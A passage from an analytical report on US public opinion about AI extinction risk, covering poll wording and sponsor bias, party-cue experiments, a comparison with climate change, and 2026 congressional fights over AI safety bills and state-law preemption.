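Organizations that want stricter AI rules paid for much of this polling, including the June survey that supplies most of the party figures. The AI Policy Institute also has ties to lobbying. In its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall, head of government affairs at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, calls the results "our polling".

A sponsor can influence a poll's result by choosing which ideas to combine in one statement. In the Human Statement poll, 80 percent preferred a statement that combined human control of AI with protecting children, privacy and real human relationships. The opposing statement combined fast progress with narrow legal liability for companies. Someone who cared only about children's safety would probably have picked the first statement, whatever they thought about controlling AI. The June poll had a similar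 flaw. It combined the claims that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should address it, so respondents who believed only one of them could not answer accurately.

The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey for Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, found that 69 percent of voters agreed AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. The agree-or-disagree format probably raised that figure, as it may have in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll.

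Question wording can also lead people to answer out of party loyalty. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked whether Democratic leaders should work hard to block "Republicans' policy" on preemption. A Democrat could say yes without having any view on AI.

The sponsors' summaries can also mislead, even when their questions are fair. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls. But in its own tables, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans supported a ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The institute also says in a heading that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but required government review had 62 percent and government-led safety standards had 61 percent.

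Toscano and Stone also conclude that no pro-AI position helps a politician, but one of their results is more favorable to the industry. When they showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks about cutting red tape and helping American companies win, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. In the June poll, only 19 percent preferred helping companies develop AI quickly when the alternative was a safety review. A supporter of faster development could therefore get a favorable result by asking about American success without mentioning safety.

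Voters can support careful AI development and still disagree about who should enforce it. When the December Fox News poll asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28 percent named the tech industry, which is some encouragement for AI companies. Another 26 percent named state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while 11 percent said AI should not be regulated.

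Sponsorship probably didn't create the majorities for safety rules, because Fox News and Quinnipiac found majorities at least as large. There is less independent evidence on preemption, because Annenberg asked who should take the lead but did not mention blocking state laws.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks measures from the June poll by their support in whichever party likes them less, because a measure needs that party's support to be bipartisan. For example, it ranks export controls by their 61 percent support among Democrats rather than their 72 percent among Republicans. All figures are percentages from AIPI.

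| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Less favorable party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88 | 83 | 86 | 83 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84 | 83 | 79 | 83 |
| Safety standards, rather than no regulation | 82 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Required safety tests before release | 72 | 72 | 69 | 72 |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | 68 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
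| State AI laws, at least until Congress acts | 73 | 67 | 70 | 67 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | 65 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary | 70 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Export controls on AI | 61 | 72 | 59 | 61 |
| Temporary ban, rather than no regulation | 73 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| Shared standards with other countries | 55 | 49 | 60 | 49 |
| Temporary ban, rather than safety standards | 26 | 18 | 19 | 18 |

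Each party's figure has a margin of error of up to about 7 points, so only the broad order is reliable. The top two measures also had an advantage because respondents saw no argument against them and no competing option. The off switch could mean anything from cutting power to data centers to controls built into computer chips, and some people who like the idea might reject a particular version. Voters in both parties are more likely to accept a law requiring safety testing, because that measure kept 72 percent support in each party after respondents read an objection.

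The table compares questions that did not mention foreign rivals with similar ones that did, to show how competition with China changes the order. It gives only the percentage support among Republicans or Trump voters, who were the less favorable group in every case.

| Measure | Rivals not mentioned | Rivals mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | 77 | 49 |
| Caution ahead of innovation or speed | 77 | about 70 |
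| Government review before release | 64 | 62 |
| Pause | 44 | about 37 |

The first row compares standards at home with standards shared with other countries, and the second compares the two Fox News polls. The third compares the June poll's two questions about government review, one likening it to drug approval and the other mentioning foreign competitors. The last compares Politico's question about a pause with its question about accepting that the United States might fall behind. The 37 percent in that row depends on a rough estimate that Trump voters preferred taking the risk by about 7 points.

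Safety standards fall from joint first to third when the question mentions rivals, while a pause stays last. Much of Republicans' reluctance is probably about international cooperation itself, since only about four in ten wanted to coordinate with other countries in the May Fox News poll, which left China out of the choice. The mention of China therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the fall. Support for government review barely changed when the question mentioned foreign competitors.

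A pause agreement that also bound China would address the worry about falling behind. But Trump voters are the group most concerned about losing the lead and, if they resemble Republicans in general, are also among the least willing to seek such an agreement.

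## Experiments on question wording and party cues

Experiments can show how firmly people hold an opinion and what would change it, which a poll can't. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different questions, warnings or endorsements, and any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from what they varied. Some experiments have tested how warnings of extinction change views of AI. The best experiments on how party leaders influence opinion concern other issues, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

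### Time limits and answer scales

In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults online. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so within 50 years. Only 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 8 percent for pandemics and 42 percent for nuclear war, the most common answer.

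That same month, YouGov asked about the likelihood of extinction without setting a time limit, and 44 percent of respondents called it somewhat or very likely. Public opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the spread in the table must come from differences between the questions.

| Question, April 2023 | Pollster | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction somewhat or very likely, no time limit | YouGov | 44 |
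| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22 |
| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9 |
| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the 10-year and 50-year questions, which came from the same survey and used the same answer scale. The result was 13 points higher for the longer period. Politico's question apparently had no deadline, so it also allowed for people who expect a catastrophe later, such as in 2150.

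Answer scales matter too. In another survey, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent, so Americans appear more or less worried depending on which figure is reported. If views were similar in September 2026, some of the 63 percent who called the risk at least moderate in the Politico poll would have put it below 15 percent.

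Politico's scale also had no answer between "moderate" and "very small", so anyone who thought the risk was small, but not tiny, had to choose a higher or lower one. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" for such people. A similar option in Politico's question would probably have lowered the 63 percent, but we can't know by how much without testing it.

People who tell a pollster they are concerned about a danger may still rarely think about it. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 72 percent of respondents worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. So the 46 percent who told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race probably included many who seldom thought about it.

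### When wording changes the party gap

The party gap in percentage points is usually smaller on a question that fewer people say yes to, even if the parties' opinions stay equally far apart. If the two groups' bell curves are 0.27 standard deviations apart, as Politico's figures imply, the gap would be about 10 points on a question that 63 percent of people say yes to, 8 points at 22 percent, and only 4 points at 9 percent, where about 11 percent of Harris voters and 7 percent of Trump voters would say yes. A pollster who added a ten-year limit to Politico's question might therefore report that the parties nearly agreed, even though nobody had changed their mind.

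Some question formats affect the parties' answers differently. When Rethink Priorities had people pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats picked AI. Democrats were far more likely to pick climate change, which left fewer of them to pick anything else. A Democrat who ranked AI a close second to climate change would have been counted the same as one who thought AI harmless. Republicans were also the more worried party in other polls that spring, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

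Arguments in a poll question can lower support for a policy without dividing the parties. YouGov tried three wordings of a question about pausing some AI research and found support between 58 and 61 percent. Rethink Priorities asked a version noting that some technology leaders disagreed with the proposal, and left out that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter proposing it. It found 51 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, and support did not vary with political identity. Democrats favored a federal AI regulator more than Republicans did, perhaps because a regulator means more government, while researchers could pause voluntarily.

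Describing the technology differently may change answers even more. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9 percent of respondents expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description and found that 48 percent did. It also offered more answer options on either side of neutral, so the 39-point difference can't be attributed to the description alone.

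None of these comparisons is a proper experiment, because different people answered the different versions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a randomized conjoint experiment in seven countries. Respondents judged invented proposals for regulating AI, and the researchers varied features such as whether a proposal favored safety or innovation to measure how much each feature added to support. Respondents preferred proposals that favored safety. The researchers had expected left-leaning respondents to favor government regulation more than right-leaning ones, but ideology did not shape support. American parties may still differ, since the experiment covered several countries and measured ideology rather than party.

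### People who agree with everything

The habit of agreeing with any statement can create a false party gap. If *a* is the share of people with this habit and *t* is the share of everyone else who truly agrees, the poll will find

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

Suppose half of the sincere respondents in both parties agree that AI threatens humanity. If 10 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other agree with every statement, the poll will show 55 and 60 percent agreement, a 5-point gap even though sincere opinion is the same in both parties. A 10-point gap would require a 20-point difference in the share who agree with everything, which seems unlikely. Agreement bias can therefore distort a party gap, but it probably can't create one as wide as those pollsters found in 2023 and 2026.

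Pollsters can avoid the problem by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, or by asking people to choose a level of risk, as Public First did.

### Careless and unrepresentative volunteers

Careless answers would change Politico's main figures only slightly. Three of the six answers count as at least moderate risk, so people who click at random are counted in that total half the time. If a tenth of respondents answered at random, the true total would be about 64 percent instead of the reported 63, and the true party gap would be about 11 points instead of 10.

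People who always click the first answer could distort the results more. If "almost certain" was listed first and 8 percent of respondents clicked it without reading, the poll would show 17 percent choosing it even if only about 10 percent of the others meant it. But such clicking would shrink a real 6-point party gap on that answer only to about 5.5 points.

Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, identify some of these people. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It dropped 79, about 3 percent, for failing the checks, not consenting or not answering. *Trump and AI* lists an attention check among the traits used for weighting, alongside age and education. Neither approach identifies people who read the question but barely consider their answer.

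Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification to correct for differences between its volunteers and the public. Its analysts estimated how traits such as age, education, party and home state were related to each answer. They used those estimates to predict the answer for every combination of traits, and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans with that combination. Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for volunteers who think differently from other people with the same traits.

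Rethink Priorities also tried weighting its sample by internet use, which barely changed the results. Where the two groups differed, infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent users, which suggests that online panels don't exaggerate fear by reaching too many heavy users. About 7 percent of adults never went online in 2021. Even if their answers differed from everyone else's by 30 points, including them would move a national total by only about 2 points.

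People may also hide what they think, perhaps because fear of extinction by AI sounds unhinged. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13, compared with the 9 percent who gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may therefore have played down their fears, or respondents may just be bad at guessing what other people think.

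### What warnings of extinction do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about extinction makes people worry more about it and care less about harms that AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 in Britain. One random group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its present harms, read about its benefits, or read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not in tone.

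The warnings had a modest effect. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale than people who read nothing. In the third, the effect was 0.25 points. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible for such a scale, a 0.25-point shift would move about 8 people in 100 past a cutoff near the middle.

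The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the effect was 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that is about half the effect found on the shorter one. The evidence was also weaker, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The more hypotheses researchers test, the more will appear true by chance. After they corrected for this, chance remained a reasonable explanation for the result on the longer scale but not for those on the shorter one.

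Reading about extinction did not consistently change how people judged present harms. In one experiment, ratings of how serious the impact of those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for focusing public campaigns on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. The ratings give that strategy some support, but they also suggest that talking about extinction doesn't make people care less about jobs.

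These results make it plausible that the warnings of September 2026 raised concern in Politico's poll by several points. The effect could have been larger, since the news that week was far more intense than five headlines. It could also have been smaller, since many Americans had heard the argument before and people usually react less to a familiar warning. The experiments measured answers soon after reading and report effects for all participants together, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether Republicans and Democrats react differently.

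### Why voters might follow their leaders

Few people have the time to work out whether an AI system could escape human control. Party-cue theory holds that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on unfamiliar issues. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes such voters as "cognitive misers", who gather only as much information as they think they need. Following a leader you generally agree with is a sensible shortcut, like following a doctor's advice.

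The theory also predicts that when leaders disagree in public, the party gap tends to be wider among college graduates than among other voters. Educated people are better at noticing where their leaders stand and at finding arguments for that position. A pollster could test this for AI by splitting each party's answers by education before and after leaders take sides.

Testing the theory is usually hard because party and ideology favor the same positions. A Republican who opposes a tax may be following the party or may just dislike taxes. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which allowed political scientists to separate the two motives. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some respondents about his liberal statements, others about his conservative ones, and a control group about neither. For example, some people read that Trump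 supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour and then said whether they supported it too, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*. The survey covered 1,300 Americans.

Many respondents moved toward whichever position they had read. The respondents most likely to follow Trump, even toward a liberal policy, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does.

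In a follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people before the 2018 election how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the election, they asked the same people for their positions, with or without telling them Trump's view. They scored opposition as −1, "don't know" as 0 and support as 1. Telling Republicans that Trump held the liberal view moved those who did not care about the issue by 0.32 in the liberal direction, and those who cared very much by 0.22. A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 people in 100 switching from opposition to support.

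Caring about an issue therefore seemed to make people somewhat less responsive to a cue that went against their party's usual ideology. When Trump's position was conservative, the pattern reversed. Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 toward his position, and those who did not care moved 0.06. The uncertainty ranges for all these estimates are wide and overlap, so the direction of the pattern is more trustworthy than its size.

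Opposing regulation is a conventional conservative position, so the second pattern probably applies to AI. If the issue becomes more important to Republicans, they may become more willing to follow Trump in opposing AI rules. Campaigners who hope that greater public attention will weaken his influence on Republican opinion could be disappointed.

If a cue with an effect of 0.18 had already reached every Trump voter in Politico's poll, it would have moved 9 in 100 of them from favoring a pause to opposing one. Trump voters favored a pause by 44 to 40 percent. Without the cue, they would have favored it by about 53 to 31, close to the 58 to 28 among Harris voters. A cue of ordinary strength could therefore explain most of the party gap on a pause. It could also explain very little of the gap, because many Trump voters may not have known what Trump thought.

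Many Republicans apparently did not know whether Trump put AI innovation or safety first. In *Trump and AI*, a survey from the two days after his "hoax" post, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation, 28 percent said safety, and 30 percent were unsure. A leader's cue can't have much effect when fewer than half of the leader's supporters agree on what it is.

### The limits of following the leader

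Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested a strong form of party-cue theory in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). Under this theory, loyalty stops people from listening, so Trump's supporters would dismiss any evidence of AI extinction risk once he has called the danger a hoax.

MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a September 2021 experiment with more than 5,000 people, all of them Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. Participants gave their views on several of 24 policy issues. Before each answer, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. For example, Trump supported waterboarding, and one message for his voters cited a Senate report to argue that it produces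 little reliable intelligence.

The party leader's position changed respondents' opinions, often by more than the argument did. But the argument changed their opinions by about the same amount whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it. Respondents seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them together. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data, and the result held up.

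If a warning about AI raised concern among Trump voters by 6 points, Trump's dismissal lowered it by 10, and the two effects added up, concern would fall by 4 points. It would have fallen by 10 without the warning, but a pollster who saw the net drop might conclude that the warning had failed. Under the strong form of the theory, the warning would make no difference to anyone who had heard Trump's view.

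This is good news for people trying to persuade Republicans of the risk, with some reservations. Respondents read a single statement of the leader's position, whereas real supporters hear it repeatedly, along with reasons to believe it. The experiment also had everyone read the opposing argument, which many people would never see in the media they follow. Finally, it tested opinions on policies, and people might respond differently to a factual claim, such as that a danger is fake.

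Voters' support also depends on who gives the cue. In an October 2025 experiment for Politico, Public First told 2,051 adults that Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed various measures. WJBC, an Illinois radio station, reports that Trump voters would accept a tax increase of $65 a month for a bill backed by Trump, but only $27 for one backed by Republican lawmakers. Harris voters would accept $61 for a bill backed by Democrats, but would need a tax cut of at least $33 to support one backed by Trump.

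The Harris voters' answers show that a cue can also push opponents away. Trump's "hoax" post may have made some Democrats more worried about AI, which would widen the party gap even if no Republicans changed their minds. *Endorsements vs. information* reports a similar effect in experiments run with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. An endorsement from Trump polarized people's responses to vaccination, while nonpartisan information rarely did so and often made people more willing to take precautions.

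Party cues also weaken when voters suspect a hidden motive. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that people followed their party significantly less after learning that lobbyists or campaign donors had shaped its position. Supporters of AI regulation can raise such suspicions by pointing to the industry's political spending, and opponents can do so by saying that the AI companies issuing warnings would gain from rules that burden smaller rivals.

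In the missing experiment on AI, researchers would show people the same safety rule with Trump's name, a Democrat's name, or no name attached. Toscano and Stone did part of this when they showed voters quotations about AI from well-known people with the names removed. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would have measured how much the names matter. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial in which participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI. The trial uses no party labels, and with 600 to 800 participants it could reliably detect only large differences between the two identity groups.

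The nearest substitute is an experiment on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and, like AI, is an unfamiliar technology with global risks. According to *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Republicans rated their support at 3.85 out of 10 when the information came from a fellow Republican and 3.48 when it came from a Democrat. Democrats gave 5.95 and 5.54. The messenger's party changed each group's rating by about 0.4 points, but the two groups remained about 2 points apart regardless of the messenger. Voters had apparently linked the technology to an existing disagreement, most likely the one over climate change.

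Voters may be doing the same with AI. Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to line up with existing political preferences (reported in Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat to jobs favored restrictions, while optimists favored retraining. The survey was not an experiment, so it can't show whether people took these beliefs from their parties or chose parties that suited them.

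### The comparison with climate change

Climate change is the obvious example of a scientific warning that became a party issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. As late as 2008, Republican nominee John McCain supported a national cap on carbon emissions. Republican leaders then turned against such limits, and Trump called global warming a hoax. In 2023, Democrats in Rethink Priorities' survey were far more likely than Republicans to name climate change as the most likely cause of human extinction.

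One possible explanation for the split is that voters followed their leaders, as party-cue theory predicts. The history is consistent with this but does not prove it, because leaders also respond to voters, and energy companies and conservative organizations were campaigning against climate policy over the same period.

AI extinction risk resembles climate change in that the danger lies mostly in the future, ordinary people can't check the science themselves, and the proposed remedies involve regulation and agreements with other countries, including China. A Republican who accepts either danger therefore comes under pressure to accept remedies the party dislikes, and can avoid that pressure by rejecting the danger.

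*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of legislators, lists four things that can turn a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the available policy tools, the groups that get involved, and the policy area the issue ends up in. Early AI policy had broad support in both parties, partly because none of these was settled and leaders had not yet given clear cues. Some are now becoming clearer. Trump treats AI mainly as a race with China, while many people warning about it treat it as a safety problem.

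AI differs most from climate change in the groups involved. Oil and coal companies had strong reasons to play down climate change, and Republican leaders who did the same sided with them. The heads of several leading AI companies have warned the public about their own products, and Musk, one of Trump's largest donors, backed a slowdown. A Republican who follows business leaders on AI will hear from some that the danger is serious and from Nvidia's Huang that it is overblown.

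The starting points also differ, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI as recently as 2023. The climate split took about twenty years to develop, while the damage was gradual and easy to blame on ordinary weather. By contrast, AI companies expect to build far more powerful systems within a few years. An AI system that attacked a hospital or a bank would be much harder to explain away than a hot summer, although the parties could still fight over whom to blame.

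## Alliances across party lines in Congress, campaigns and the 2026 elections

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on AI most successfully when blocking proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Since then, lawmakers from both parties have written bills to test or restrain the most powerful AI systems, but Congress has passed none of them.

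### The fight over state AI laws

The moratorium came from the House, which voted in May 2025 to keep states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz. She then dropped the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to delete the provision.

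The 99 votes overstate how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to delete his own provision once it was clearly going to lose, and so did other Republicans who would have accepted a moratorium. The senators who did oppose it had different reasons, from children's safety to the authority of the states, and could vote together without agreeing on one.

Within months, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. In November 2025 they circulated new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left it out.

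Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and it put some broadband money at risk for states that had them. It asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The order gave the administration a way to put pressure on states, but canceling their laws still required a court or Congress because a president can't do that by order.

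Some of that pressure fell on Republicans. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused, campaigned against the money that AI companies and tech billionaires were putting into elections, and won his race for the state Senate in June. His win shows that a Republican could defy Trump on AI and still win, though one state race is weak evidence about Republicans nationally.

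By summer 2026, the debate in Congress had shifted from whether to override state AI laws to what states should get in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that combined federal AI rules with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut it, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and much more sweeping rules.

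The draft would have given companies that dislike state AI laws a single national rulebook for three years, and given people worried about AI federal requirements in return. Such deals are hard to close because the two sides value overriding state laws so differently. Safety campaigners would lose if weak federal rules replaced state laws for three years, which is a long time in AI, while a company may prefer the state laws it already has to strong federal rules.

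As of December 2026, no federal law overrides state AI rules yet, and the executive order is still the main tool against them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

### Bills with sponsors in both parties

The September warnings revived several older proposals, which Solender (2026) listed in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on September 15, the last day of Politico's interviews. The table also includes the Senate talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

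| Sponsors | What they proposed | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | A federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asking leaders for a vote |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | A "kill switch" that a person can activate in every AI system | Lieu promoting the bill in public |
| Trahan (D) and Obernolte (R), House | Comprehensive federal rules, the Frontier Act | Sponsors promoting the bill |
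| Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D), Senate | An AI safety bill | No agreed text |

Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut had introduced their bill a year earlier. It would require companies to submit their most powerful systems to a Department of Energy program before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would look for signs that people could lose control of a system and advise Congress on superintelligence. In their September letter to congressional leaders, the two senators cited swarms of AI agents hacking public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

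Hawley also worked with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a 2025 liability bill that would treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a defective one could sue its developer in federal court. The bill would make unsafe systems expensive for developers without requiring anyone to prove in advance that a system is safe. Liability of this kind would help somewhat against ordinary harms but not against extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

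The Cruz and Klobuchar talks had the best chance of producing a law in 2026, because Cruz ran the committee that would handle it. On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold described a dispute over how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning that the committee could not work on the text until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

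The senators were already disagreeing three days before Trump called extinction risk a hoax, so his post can't have started the dispute, though it can't have made it any easier for a Republican to make concessions. Coxon's warning was recent and both negotiators wanted a bill, but they still could not agree on the text.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, let members leave for a six-week recess without acting on AI and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Solender also reports that Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam founded a new caucus on small AI businesses. The caucus planned to start work on a federal framework, but joining it does not commit members to support any bill.

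### Trump after the "hoax" post

Trump sounded less dismissive as the autumn went on. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). That month he also said AI executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

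On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These statements are consistent if a guardrail means something other than a law that binds companies, such as a task force of officials, a promise signed by executives or an agreement between governments. Trump seems open to such an agreement. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, he said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

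Mandatory testing is harder to classify. It could be a guardrail or robust regulation, depending on who runs the tests and whether a failed test stops a release. A Republican senator looking for a cue in Trump's statements that month could have found support for voting either way. Republicans had less room to choose just after the "hoax" post.

### What Democrats want to do with Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The party wants to move quickly on AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), but Democratic senators have made quite different proposals.

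John Hickenlooper of Colorado made AI safety part of the contest for majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on November 19, he asked both men to have a plan ready on the first day. He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that days earlier he had spoken of racing China while regulating the most advanced models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated.

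Van Hollen answered with a plan to pass bills that already had bipartisan support, set up a joint committee and let existing committees do more oversight. The plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu was privately pitching a similar idea to Democratic leaders.

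Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went furthest, calling on December 7 for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a halt to data center construction and to sales of advanced chips to China. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

Democrats can't pass most of this alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the party could hold at most 56 seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate means 67 votes if all senators vote, including at least 11 Republicans.

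Supporters of a testing bill seem able to win over four Republican senators, since Hawley has sponsored one and Cruz spent weeks negotiating over another safety bill. They are much less likely to find eleven who would vote to override a Trump veto, so the bill's chances depend a good deal on whether he would sign something he could describe as a guardrail.

### Campaigns that joined left and right

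Outside Congress, the broadest alliances have also formed to oppose proposals. The Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, for example, both opposed the moratorium on state laws.

A more ambitious statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who advised both Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The statement is the clearest case of prominent people on the right and left endorsing the same remedy for a shared fear. But signing a statement is easy for a public figure, and Bannon and Rice did not have to decide who would judge the scientific agreement or what would happen to a company that ignored the ban.

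In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

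This alliance was between accelerationists and safety researchers rather than between the two parties. Both groups can think Anthropic is a hypocrite, but safety researchers object to its part in the AI race, while accelerationists may object to its warnings, so a bill would split them at once. The statement could even weaken a coalition for safety rules, because Anthropic is the main company paying to campaign for them.

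### Election money

AI companies and their investors spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They spent it through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

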